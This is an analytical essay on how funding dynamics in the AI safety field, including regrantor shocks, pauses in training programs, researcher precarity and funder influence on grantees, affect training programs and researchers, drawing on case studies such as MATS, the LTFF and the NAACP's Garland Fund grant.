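By late 2025, MATS was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", according to its representative Ryan Kidd. It supported 100 fellows in each of two programs a year, and wanted to expand both to 120 and add a third. MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* invited applications for the third program, which was due to run from September 28 to December 4, 2026.

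This history supports the case for a single committed funder. AI Safety Camp appealed to many small donors and never knew whether its next edition would happen, while MATS had a large backer and could plan. But MATS would now lose more if that backer left. At Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each additional fellow, 240 fellows would cost $9.8 million a year, excluding the autumn cohort. A new majority funder would have to give at least $4.9 million, more than Manifund expects the LTFF and its successor to give to all recipients in 2026. SFF, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation could afford it, though none has said it would.

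### How the LTFF passed on a shock

A large donor's decision can affect people who have never dealt with that donor if they get their funding through a regrantor. This happened when the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) contracted after several years of rapid growth.

In 2019 and 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund gave away about $450,000 in each of three rounds a year, or $1.35 million a year, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Its lifetime total was just under $35 million. If Manifund's estimates for 2024 and 2025 are right, the fund gave away about $25 million of that in other years. Its first two years and last few months probably account for only a few million, so it must have paid out roughly $7 million a year from 2021 to 2023.

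In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Open Philanthropy began to separate. The two had shared staff, and EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, announced that the fund's chair would step down after joining Open Philanthropy. EA Funds told donors in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that Open Philanthropy would no longer guarantee it any money. Open Philanthropy would instead temporarily add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

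A two-to-one match makes a regrantor more sensitive to changes in how much its small donors give. If they give $1 million, grantees get $3 million. If they give $500,000 less, grantees get $1.5 million less.

When a regrantor's income falls, its funding for new applicants, including those coming from training programs, can fall by a larger proportion. Suppose a regrantor has $6 million and spends $2 million of it renewing grants. If its income falls by a third, to $4 million, and it still renews them all, the money for new grants falls by half, from $4 million to $2 million.

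When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure, it had about $3.7 million left, three times its estimated payouts for all of 2025. It may have been short of money earlier, but by then it mainly lacked people willing to run it. The fund explained that its managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that more funders now covered the same ground.

The LTFF's applicants still had to adjust. The fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects. The rest went to the Transformative AI Fund, which usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and warned that it would be slower at first. The Risks and Resilience Fund also had to change its plans. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 the fund had relied on two evaluators to recommend grants, the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and that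 both were closing.

### From demand to jobs

Training programs respond to demand with a long delay. When funders notice that organizations want to hire or that many people are applying, they offer money. The program then hires staff, recruits mentors and selects a class, so its graduates start looking for jobs a year or more after the funders first noticed the demand.

MATS's current calendar shows how long the last part alone takes. Applications for its next winter cohort closed on September 6, 2026. The 12-week program starts on January 19, 2027, and cleverhack reports that fellows can then stay for another 6 to 12 months. Someone who applied in September 2026 will therefore be looking for work at some point between April 2027 and April 2028.

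Funding can change a lot between when fellows apply to a program and when they finish it. Some MATS alumni have used LTFF grants to do independent research. Applicants for the winter 2024–25 cohort may have hoped to do the same, but by the time they finished, the LTFF was making far fewer grants.

Application numbers are also a poor guide to how many people a program should train. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg reports spending months applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success. If 1,000 people each apply to five programs, the programs receive 5,000 applications. If one program closes and its applicants try the others instead, the remaining programs receive more applications, even though nobody new has become interested.

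The field may now lack places for graduates to work. Ellen wrote in the eleventh edition's appeal that the shortage had shifted from training to salaries and management. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes plenty of fellowships and courses, but too few organizations to hire the people who finish them. MATS has responded with a track for people who want to start organizations and a salaried residency for up to 30 researchers a year.

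Kidd reported that 80% of MATS graduates who finished before 2025 work on AI safety, a strong record even though MATS chose them from a very large number of applicants. But they came from smaller cohorts, so the figure can't show whether the field will absorb more than 200 graduates a year.

### When growth doesn't continue

A program can shrink even if no funder reduces its grant. Suppose a program spends $200,000 on staff and $20,000 on each trainee, so that $600,000 covers 20 trainees. Its income has doubled in each of the past two years, so the director expects $1.2 million and doubles the staff before the funder decides. If the funder gives $600,000 again, staff will take $400,000 of it, and the program can train only 10 people.

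| | Staff cost | Left for trainees | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $200,000 | $400,000 | 20 |
| Next year, as planned | $400,000 | $800,000 | 40 |
| Level funding, new staff stay | $400,000 | $200,000 | 10 |
| Level funding, new staff leave after six months | $300,000 | $300,000 | 15 |

The funder hasn't reduced its support, but the class is a quarter to a half smaller. Apart Research made a similar mistake in assuming its income would keep growing in 2025.

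Waiting for certainty can also mean training fewer people. If the director hadn't hired anyone, the program would have trained 20 people whatever the funder decided, because it would have had no staff for a larger class. By hiring early and correcting after six months, it trains 40 if the larger grant arrives and 15 if it doesn't. Hiring early therefore trains more people on average whenever the larger grant has more than a 20% chance of arriving. The calculation leaves out the harm to people who are laid off, but it shows why a sensible director will sometimes expand for a grant that doesn't arrive.

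Expansion looks attractive again in 2026. The Transformative AI Fund expects a great deal of new money from people who have grown rich from AI, and it wants organizations to be ready. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that these donors could intend to give an extra $37–100 billion a year across all causes. Programs that grow early will have made the right decision if the money arrives, but if it comes late, they could repeat the experience of 2023 with larger payrolls.

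Funders can reduce this risk by telling grantees whether an increase is likely to last. When Coefficient raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $1 billion, it called the increase a one-off surge. A training program that received such a warning could rent extra space for a year and hire staff on fixed-term contracts.

### Is a pause cheap?

If a program can skip a cohort and start again later, these swings matter much less. A pause frees money for better uses, and the program will still have its curriculum and list of past mentors next year.

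Pausing a program may save little. By AI Safety Camp's own budgets, pausing its full edition would have saved donors only $25,000. With $15,000 in new donations and $21,000 left over from earlier camps, it could have paid its two organizers $18,000 each to stay available and support ten projects. With $40,000 in new donations and the same surplus, it could have paid them $30,500 each to run the full edition of 25 projects.

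Stopping completely would save more, but the organizers would find other jobs. Ellen argued that restarting the camp would cost more than keeping it going, but she was raising money, which gave her a reason to say so, and she gave no figures. As a rough estimate, if two new organizers needed six months to rebuild the program at the camp's usual rate of $7,000 a month each, restarting would cost $84,000. That would be enough to keep the existing organizers available for more than two years. On that estimate, a short pause would cost more than it saved, but a pause of three years or more might be worth it.

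The camp has found organizers hard to replace. Its operations coordinator left after the 2023 salary freeze, and Linsefors stepped down before the eleventh edition. Austin Chen of Manifund wondered whether the camp was in a vicious cycle in which organizers left because there was too little money and funders stayed away because there were too few organizers. Linsefors said that wasn't the reason, and that running the same event repeatedly had become draining. The camp was still looking for a third organizer when it raised money for its twelfth edition.

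There is less evidence about mentors. MATS had 78 applicants to mentor its winter 2024–25 cohort, so it could probably replace the few who made other plans during a pause, but a small program built around three or four researchers could not. Uncertain funding can disrupt mentor recruitment even without a pause. For summer 2024, MATS announced some of its mentors and hoped to add others as it confirmed more funding.

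Applicants seem more forgiving. AI Safety Camp received about 220 applications a year from 2022 to 2024, and 405 for the edition after it publicly warned that it might close. However, it has kept running an edition each year, so these figures don't show how applicants would respond to a cancellation. Someone who had turned down a job or a PhD place to attend a cancelled edition might not do so again.

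AI Safety Camp is fairly good evidence against the fourth premise, since it shrank, kept running and has partly recovered. But it did so because two people worked on the ninth edition without pay, which few organizers can afford to do. A funder can make contraction less damaging by paying for a program's permanent staff separately from its trainees. Open Philanthropy did this for MATS when it covered 12 months of running costs without paying for another cohort. MATS could then have run a smaller cohort, or none, and still had its staff the following year.

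## Job insecurity among people paid by grants

A grant can keep an organization open and still leave the people it pays unsure of their income. This precarity, meaning uncertainty about whether and when a person will next be paid, is different from low pay. Fellows at the AI company Anthropic get $3,850 a week, but only for four months, according to the unofficial guide *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. Some people face both precarity and low pay. In Manifund's *Career transition into AI control after postdoc*, a researcher asked for $15,520 to cover six months, including just $1,800 a month to live on.

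### Grantees, employees and fellows

An independent researcher on a personal grant has no employer, knows when the money will stop, and has to find the next grant alone. An employee of a group with less than a year of funding left has a salary and usually some benefits, but may not know how soon the money could run out. A fellow receives a fixed stipend, often for three to five months, and then has to find a job or another source of funding.

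A job at an established organization can also end suddenly. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest research groups, cut its agent foundations team when it changed strategy. Abram Demski, a member of the team, writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process, followed by grant applications and a job search, took up much of his research time for half a year.

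Nobody seems to have published a count of the people in each position. In a 2026 forum comment, zsolt kelly bene cites an estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organizations in 2025 and a forecast of 2,000–2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a fellowship place lasts only a few months. If the average is three months, 2,250 places, the midpoint of the forecast, would provide as much work as about 560 year-round jobs, or about half the estimated number of staff.

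When MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programs in 2024, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS also followed up with 18 fellows five months after they finished an extension of the program. According to zsolt kelly bene's summary, six were independent researchers, three worked at established organizations and three were unemployed.

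Some fellows go from one fellowship to another. Christopher Clay examined 647 alumni profiles from nine programs for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* and found that 11.1% did another fellowship afterward. Among the research fellowships, the share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA. Clay thought this looked inefficient, but a commenter pointed out that some people may need six months rather than three to change careers. Clay also estimated, very roughly, that 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but that figure doesn't show how many had steady jobs.

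### Six months on a personal grant

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is by a software developer in southern Japan who lived on $5,000 a month while doing independent research. The developer wrote that this sounds like a lot to a student but not to a software engineer, and that the money also had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounts, and savings for periods without a grant.

The table shows how far the same monthly amount would go for a self-employed researcher in the United States with a six-month grant of $30,000 and no other income. It assumes that health insurance costs $500 a month.

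| | Left per month, before income tax |
|---|---|
| The grant | $5,000 |
| After Social Security and Medicare taxes | $4,294 |
| After health insurance | $3,794 |
| If the money also has to cover a two-month wait for the next grant | $2,720 |

The wait reduces the researcher's monthly budget by more than either the taxes or the insurance. A regular employee would pay only half of those taxes, because the employer pays the rest. A self-employed grantee also usually can't claim the unemployment benefits that an employee usually could after losing a job.

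Some countries exempt research grants from tax, as they do scholarships, but grantees can't always rely on their funder to know the rules. FTX told the freelancer who blogs at Aceso Under Glass that no tax was due on its grants. The blogger dismissed this at the time as ordinary messiness, but later considered it the clearest sign that something was wrong at the FTX Foundation.

A personal grant also may not qualify someone for a work visa. The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, requires an employer to sponsor it. If a nonprofit runs out of money and closes, an employee on that visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

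Organizations can wait four months for a grant to be renewed. To avoid a gap in funding, a researcher on a six-month grant who faces the same wait must apply again after two months, with very little finished work to show. The decision alone can take four months. In 2023, one Long-Term Future Fund applicant reported waiting about four months and getting no reply to two emails.

Filling in the forms may be the easy part of applying for a position in AI safety. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes its author's application for an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a university research group. The application took one hour and a programming test took two, after which the author was left waiting for an invitation to the next round.

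The founder of AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, describes losing a lot of sleep over a pending application. In *Uncommon career advice*, the founder argues that certainty matters more than speed, and that waiting 35 days for a decision expected in 30 is worse than waiting 85 days for one expected in 90. Publishing an average response time doesn't help much, because an applicant who has waited slightly longer than average still can't tell whether the decision is late.

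AI Safety Support ran out of money while it waited for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide. The founder writes in *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* that by then, even full funding wouldn't have been enough reason to keep running it until the next application.

The founder wanted funders to use fixed rounds with decision dates they could easily meet. A grantmaker replied that some of the most valuable grants need very quick decisions, while other applications take a long time to evaluate. That is a good reason not to put everyone in the same round, but a funder could still give each applicant a separate decision date.

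### Individuals after the FTX collapse

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a $158,000 grant from the FTX Future Fund. The money hadn't arrived when FTX failed in November. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that Kettnaker's college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day.

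Savings made FTX's collapse much easier to handle. The Aceso Under Glass blogger usually worked for several clients and kept savings for periods without any, so stopping the FTX project was fairly routine. An acquaintance of the blogger had quit a job and moved to another country expecting FTX's money to continue, and then had to pay to move back and start again.

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for career transitions after FTX collapsed, enough to support 25 people for six months at $5,000 a month each. It didn't publish how many people received the money or what happened to them. One student told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had probably received FTX grants of $10,000 to $50,000. Many had already been paid and may not have needed help, so the number of FTX grantees doesn't measure how much need went unmet.

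Open Philanthropy also had a regular program for people changing careers, which BlueDot now runs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding*, it accepted that applicants' plans might fail, but mainly wanted to support people who couldn't find enough money elsewhere. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for things that would happen anyway, but it also means most recipients depend on a single funder from the start.

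### What surveys show about insecure research jobs

In 2026, 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, discussed a survey in which 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges of their work. About 59% had experienced burnout, and 52% said the challenges at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. The survey covered people working on several causes, including animal welfare, and only 60 to 110 answered each question. Even if they had been a random sample, the 45% figure could easily be off by 10 points.

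The published results don't separate people on short grants from those with permanent jobs, so they can't show whether job insecurity caused any of the distress.

Readers of *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a forum post about the survey, disagreed about the cause of the distress. One argued that early-career academics suffer from bad pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. That reader concluded that if people in AI safety are just as distressed, the subject itself is probably to blame. Zsolt kelly bene replied that much of the AI safety workforce also has insecure jobs, so comparing them with academics can't isolate the effect of thinking about catastrophe. The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that insecurity is the main cause.

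Surveys of academics are much larger. In *Nature*'s survey of 7,600 postdocs, who usually work on fixed-term contracts, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis of nine studies covering 15,626 PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24%. Both figures come from a comparison that zsolt kelly bene compiled with GPT.

These surveys show that distress is common in academic jobs that are often insecure, but they don't measure how the same people would fare with longer contracts. Postdocs and PhD students also deal with demanding supervisors, long hours and competition for permanent posts, any of which could contribute to their distress.

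The academic figures could understate job insecurity in AI safety, because many grants and fellowships in the field last months, while postdocs' contracts usually last years. They could also overstate it, because machine learning researchers who lose a grant, unlike historians, can often find well-paid jobs at technology companies.

Research on academic grant applications may apply better, because the process is similar. *Grieving academic grant rejections*, by Kirby, MacArtney, Almack and colleagues, describes the emotional work of imagining futures that depend on a grant. The founder of AI Safety Support says that someone refused a second grant after working on a project for a year might feel fired by a person they had never met.

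Researchers could test the effect of job insecurity fairly cheaply by asking AI safety workers how many months of guaranteed pay they have left. A follow-up survey of the same people a year later could show whether those who had fewer months left were more likely to burn out or leave.

### How insecurity might harm the work

People who must soon apply for more money have a reason to choose projects that produce results quickly. The developer in Japan had nine months of funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, then left the field after two other funders refused to take over. The developer considered it a serious mistake to have chased results and jobs from the beginning instead of spending 2016–2018 learning the basics of machine learning.

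This is one person's account, and the developer blamed nobody else. Much of the rush also came before the funding. The developer later thought that doing projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area. Comparing the projects that similar researchers choose on short and long grants would be a better test, but no such comparison seems to exist.

Grantees may also avoid criticizing funders. The founder of AI Safety Support worried that a follow-up email would seem pushy to the person who would decide whether the founder kept a job. After the closure, several people privately shared their own bad experiences. At least one had drafted a post about theirs but didn't feel comfortable publishing it.

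This testimony is believable, but the founder acknowledged hearing from many more unhappy applicants after announcing the closure. The complaints are also about how funders treat applicants, and don't show that anyone changed a research finding to please a funder.

Insecurity can also drive people away from grant-funded work. One alumnus told MATS that working on short-term grants was "too stressful for me now that I've tried it." The founder of AI Safety Support spoke to others who had won funding more than once but found the process so unpleasant that they didn't reapply. Nobody has measured how common this is.

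### Departures to AI companies

Some people leave grant-funded work for AI companies, but the available figures don't show that insecurity is the reason. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellowship alumni (around 30 people) worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. In the 2024 MATS survey, only one of the 72 respondents was working on making AI more capable, though two other alumni later reported doing so.

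A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a company's safety team stays in the field. One MATS alumnus planned to pause a PhD to join such a team at Anthropic, for reasons that included useful research, experience and savings. The alumnus didn't mention job security.

Company pay would attract people even if every grant lasted three years. Anthropic's fellowship pays about $16,700 a month, roughly three and a half times the $4,800 that MATS paid in summer 2023. It guarantees only four months of work, so people can't be accepting it for the length of the contract. But it may lead to a permanent job. Over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time, according to the unofficial guide.

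Money isn't everyone's main concern. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. But these alumni had already benefited from the program, and people who couldn't afford to work unpaid may never have applied.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* notes that nobody appears to have studied what fellows would have done without their fellowships. Without them, some of the fellows who joined companies might have done so earlier, or might never have worked on AI safety. Longer grants are a reasonable way to keep researchers at nonprofits, but they will remain untested until someone compares these fellows with similar people who had secure funding.

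### Short grants as a test of talent

A short grant lets a funder try out someone with no track record. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes its funding as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", and it gives to individuals as well as organizations. If it had to promise every newcomer several years of pay, it could support far fewer of them.

Suppose a funder has $600,000, each researcher costs $5,000 a month, and one newcomer in five turns out to be very good. The funder could fund five people for two years and expect to find one very good researcher. Or it could fund ten people for six months, expect to find two, and use the remaining $300,000 to support both for another two and a half years.

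The second plan is clearly better for the research if six months is long enough to judge someone. That may be true of a programmer running experiments, but it is doubtful for a theorist or someone who still has to learn the basics. The plan also works only if the funder keeps enough money for the people who do well. A funder that spent everything on first grants would find more good researchers but have no money left to keep them.

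Funding after a training program may have become harder to get, though the evidence is weak. In a 2025 survey by MATS, about 77% of respondents from its fourth to sixth programs reported receiving funding after the program, compared with 25% from the seventh and eighth. But the newer alumni had less time to apply, some may have found jobs instead, and MATS counted blank answers as "no".

Short tests also shift much of the risk onto the people taking them. In the example, eight of the ten researchers would have to find other work after six months. The funder could pay each of them for one extra month while they looked. That would cost $40,000 and still leave enough to support the two best researchers for another 26 months each.

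## How organizations fit their work to a main funder's priorities

A group that depends on one funder has a reason to do work the funder likes. It might survive by changing course but give up its most valuable work. Agreement between a funder and its grantees is weak evidence that the grantees changed course, though, because a funder would mostly support groups it agreed with anyway.

### How a funder and its grantees come to agree

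Suppose a field has 50 groups, ten of which study how to monitor AI systems. A new funder cares only about monitoring, so it funds only those ten. All its grantees share its priorities, though none has changed its work.

That is only one of four processes that can look the same from outside:

| Process | What happens | What the group would have done without this funder |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The funder picks groups that already do what it wants | The same work, if it could find the money |
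| Request | The funder asks a group to change its plans | Its original plan |
| Anticipation | The group guesses what the funder wants and changes unasked | Its original plan |
| Founding | The funder decides what should exist and recruits people to run it | Probably nothing, because the group wouldn't exist |

A grantee adapts to a funder's priorities only by responding to the funder's requests or by anticipating what the funder wants. Requests are easier to study because they leave drafts and emails. Anticipation may leave no record if a director drops an idea before writing it down. The director may also guess wrong and needlessly abandon work the funder would have paid for.

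Selection can make a field look as if it has adapted to its main funder. If the groups that refuse to change run out of money, the survivors will agree with the funder even though none of them changed. The Center for AI Policy, for example, kept its blunt message about extinction and closed, though its internal problems probably contributed.

### Resource dependence theory

In 1978 the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out what became known as resource dependence theory. No organization produces everything it needs, so whoever controls what it lacks has some power over it. That power is greater when the resource is more important, when its holder has more freedom to decide who gets it, and when it is harder to find elsewhere.

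On all three counts, Coefficient Giving should have great power over many AI safety groups. Its grants pay for most of their work, it can refuse anyone for almost any reason, and few other funders could replace it. The theory predicts that these groups will comply with its wishes more than groups with several funders do, but also that they will try to reduce their dependence on it, as GiveWell did by capping Coefficient's share of its operating costs.

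Nonprofit Quarterly (2011) quotes a gentler version by Kevin Kearns, in which a nonprofit and its funders agree on goals, often without spelling them out, and then negotiate a steady income. In this version, the funder may compromise too.

Comparing dependent groups with independent ones is a poor test of whether dependence makes groups fit their work to a funder's priorities, because dependent groups would also resemble their funder if it chose groups that already shared its priorities. A better test is whether existing grantees change their work after their funder changes its priorities.

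### Lebanese NGOs and two changeable donors

*Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors* (AbouAssi, 2012) describes such a case in Lebanon. The study used documents and interviews to trace how four environmental nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) in the same region each responded as two foreign government aid agencies changed their priorities. It covered four funding cycles, from the early 1990s until after the 2006 war. Each NGO spent about $100,000 a year and had worked with several donors for at least 12 years.

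One of the agencies went from rural development to welfare services, then to good governance, then to democracy. This is what the four NGOs did with its money:

| Donor's priority | NGO1 | NGO2 | NGO3 | NGO4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural development | Reforestation | Research on farming | Tree planting and clean-ups | Irrigation |
| Welfare services | Selling goods made from recycled materials | No grant | Services for older people | No grant |
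| Good governance | Environmental advocacy | No grant | Citizenship | Citizenship |
| Democracy | Public participation in environmental affairs | No grant | Voting choices | Youth participation in elections |

NGO1 kept its funding by finding an environmental version of each of the donor's new themes. NGO2 stopped applying, although the donor kept inviting it to. NGO3, which began by planting trees, later ran a project about elections. Its representative reasoned that the people it served needed the new services "and there was the money."

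Across both donors, the NGOs had 24 chances to take funding after the first cycle and took 14. Seven of those 14 projects had no clear link to the environment. NGO3 and NGO4, the two NGOs with less varied funding, ran all seven, as resource dependence theory predicts.

AbouAssi sorted NGOs' responses to donors using terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. An NGO can leave ("exit"), try to change the donor's mind ("voice") or comply automatically ("loyalty"). AbouAssi added "adjustment" for an NGO that deliberately changes its work to suit the donor. One representative described persuading a donor's local office to accept projects close to the NGO's mission, and waiting when that failed. So a grantee and its funder can also come to agree because the funder changes its mind.

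AbouAssi limited the category of "loyalty" to NGOs that donors had founded. Donors had founded none of the four NGOs in the study, so it can't show whether being founded by a donor makes an NGO obedient.

Four NGOs are too few to establish what role dependence played. A firm mission may help a group attract varied donors and also make it less willing to drift, which would explain why the two go together. NGO1 and NGO2 also behaved very differently from each other, although both had varied funding. AbouAssi concluded that dependence was only part of the explanation.

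AbouAssi got a similar result in a larger test, a dissertation also titled *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors*, which mapped the networks of environmental NGOs in Lebanon and used regression to predict how each would respond. NGOs were more likely to adjust when the donor's money was critical to them and they had fewer sources of funding. Among NGOs that didn't adjust, dependence had no effect on whether they argued with the donor or left. NGOs with a more central place in the network were more likely to argue, so good connections may protect a group's agenda as effectively as having other donors.

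People who manage donor-funded projects for public institutions recognized the pattern. In *Donor Networks and NGOs*, a commentary on a later version of the model, they wrote that their own responses had often reflected how much money the donor committed and how deep the relationship was.

### What studies of US environmental groups add

Research on US environmental groups gives more evidence about which groups funders choose. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (2017) matched foundation grants from 1961 to 2000 with a list of the environmental organizations active in those years. Foundations favored groups that were older, held mainstream views or avoided protest. Some of those groups may have avoided protest to get grants, but we can't tell from a record of who received money.

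*Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency* mapped the environmental grants that selected California foundations made in 2000 and measured how much the grantees relied on foundations. According to the published version, Delfin and Tang (2007), the most reliant grantees were younger, had fewer paying members and avoided local and toxics issues. This is consistent with the finding that foundations favored older groups, since an older group can receive larger grants and still have plenty of other income.

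Most AI safety nonprofits are young and have no paying members, so on this evidence, heavy reliance on foundations is normal for such groups. Delfin and Tang found that no single theory explained the pattern, and they left the effect of foundation money on grantees for later research.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The best-documented dispute over a funder's influence concerns the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). In the 1910s and 1920s, the NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. From the 1930s, it became famous for fighting segregated schools.

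*The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) argues that a funder caused much of that change. The Garland Fund began in 1922 with an inheritance of about $1 million that Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, had at first refused. He told the fund's directors not to control the policies of the groups they supported. One of its early grants was $2,500 for the NAACP's anti-lynching campaign.

In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to design their own projects. A committee then drew up a plan for the NAACP to pursue equal rights through the courts. Its first version would have cost about $300,000, including $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The final version, for $100,000, covered schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, and left lynching out. The directors approved it by six votes to five. When the Depression shrank the fund's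 assets, the plan was cut back until only schools remained.

Part of Francis's evidence comes from the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940, which she coded by subject. The board gave racial violence the most attention every year until 1931, after which its attention to education rose sharply.

The other is a set of letters from 1930 between Walter White of the NAACP and Morris Ernst, a director of the fund. Ernst complained that White was slow to send cost estimates. White answered that if Ernst would explain exactly what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." When White finally sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, he added that he had "no pride of authorship."

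The NAACP was in a weak position to refuse. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported it and no donor had given it $1,000 or more.

Francis uses the term "movement capture" for a funder's use of money to redirect what a movement works on. She finds the rival explanation, that the NAACP strategically changed its focus to survive, incomplete. In her view, it leaves out how little power Black leaders had relative to wealthy white funders, and it relies on the funders' papers as proof of what those leaders wanted.

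Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, replies that NAACP leaders had their own reasons to care about schools. W. E. B. Du Bois had applied to the fund for money to study unequal school spending in the South. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and sat on the fund's board, argued that better schools would help Black workers take their place in the industrial world. Witt adds that the fund ended up paying barely $30,000, about 3% of its total spending, and that the NAACP and its legal arm carried on the campaign for 25 years.

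Capture depends on how much the money mattered to the NAACP, so the 3% figure, which measures how much the campaign mattered to the fund, is irrelevant. The promise of $100,000 also shaped the plan, although most of the money never arrived. The NAACP's long commitment to the campaign is a better objection, because an organization that was only trying to please a funder would have had little reason to continue.

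White's letters are strong evidence that he wrote the proposal to suit Ernst, but they can't show what the NAACP would have done without the fund. Its leaders believed that their newspaper advertisements had sharply reduced lynching by the mid-1920s, so they might have turned to other problems anyway. The minutes are also an imperfect guide, because a board naturally spends more time on any project that has just won a large grant.

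Johnson's recommendations support Francis's account. In a 1924 report to the fund, he put the campaign against lynching first and help for Black schools last. He did include schools, though, so the fund seems to have mostly reordered the NAACP's existing priorities.

### Signs of adaptation in AI safety

Nobody has published a comparable study of AI safety groups, and the available evidence is mostly testimony from people with something at stake.

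Jack Lewars, the donor adviser, writes on his Substack Funding Anthropalypse (2026) that he has been in strategy meetings where organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Organizations that fit their plans to a funder's expected views would ask this question. But he doesn't name the organizations or say what they decided, and he works with donors to several causes, so they may not have been AI safety groups. A sensible director would ask the same question about any large funder and might then go ahead regardless.

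Apart Research says it resisted fitting its work to funders' priorities. During its 2025 funding crisis, its co-founder Esben Kran wrote that Apart could have focused more on research agendas that were popular and had open calls for proposals, but chose not to because it believed neglected agendas were more valuable. Kran was asking readers for money at the time and had reason to present Apart as principled. Still, the choice probably cost Apart funding, since Kran observed that groups with a single technical agenda raised money more easily.

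A group that doesn't tailor its work to funders can still move away from its own priorities if, like Apart, it finds project money easier to get than general support. Suppose a group wants to spend half its time on training and half on research, but can find money for all of the research and only a third of the training. If it accepts that money, research will make up three quarters of its work, even though no funder asked for this and the director believes in training as much as before.

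Apart also had little chance to argue its case or, in AbouAssi's terms, to use voice. Kran wrote that Apart usually learned of funders' doubts only after the funders had decided, although it often had fairly good answers. A group in that position has more reason to guess in advance what a funder will object to.

### Coefficient's influence on plans

Coefficient Giving is open about trying to influence what its grantees do. Its AI staff often reshape proposals while investigating them, and it says it is especially proud of encouraging grantees such as Redwood and Epoch to bring it bigger plans.

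Asking a group to do more of its existing work is a mild request, but it becomes a stronger one if the expansion includes different work. Epoch, for instance, is adding programs on the economics of AI as it expands. Coefficient doesn't specify whether Epoch or Coefficient's own grantmakers proposed these programs, so Epoch may be adapting to its funder, or it may simply be able to afford work it had long wanted to do.

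Coefficient Giving also helps create organizations. It writes that when it thinks one should exist and doesn't, "we consider it part of our jobs to help create ..." In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who might start ambitious AI safety projects. It thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting such projects. Its staff have a list of projects they want someone to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors. They closed one open call for proposals partly to make time to find founders.

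This resembles the Garland Fund's decision in 1929, though Coefficient has gone less far, since it still renews grants and considers some proposals from outside. Both changes risk shutting out ideas that the funder would never have had itself but sometimes hears from applicants, because a funder that starts from its own list mostly finds people to carry out ideas it already has.

### The Resolution grant

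Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution could be seen as the clearest case of a funder creating an organization. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution can count on $108 million and will get the other $52 million only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Coefficient is its only initial funder. The grant was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation.

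Resolution's research plan seems to have come from its founders. At launch, the group said it would pursue several mathematical and experimental approaches to alignment at once, with AI systems doing much of the research. It planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had worked for years on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge them. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post in mathematics to apply a theory of how neural networks learn.

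The launch announcement is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, because it could already reflect something Coefficient had suggested. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the group's founding to June and the news of the grant to the week of July 10. Six weeks before July 10 was May 29, so Coefficient and the founders had probably begun talking before the launch.

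Even so, selection is the more likely explanation, given the founders' earlier careers. Coefficient apparently found people who already wanted to do this work and funded them to do it on a much larger scale. The published conditions concern hiring and computing, and don't tie the money to a particular research result. With Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute and whatever comes out of Project Tailwind, Coefficient's role may be closer to that of a founder.

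Resolution will still have reasons to adapt to funders' priorities later. It currently has one funder to impress, and it hopes eventually to raise at least ten times its initial target. Once it has shown some success, it plans to seek money from a mixture of sources. It will also give out a small part of the grant itself, so other researchers may start to consider what Resolution will think of their work.

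### The argument that adaptation does harm

Adapting to a funder's priorities isn't bad in itself. When a group drops a weak plan because its funder spotted the flaw, everyone is better off. The argument that adaptation damages the field depends on four premises.

1. Grantees change their plans to suit their main funder.
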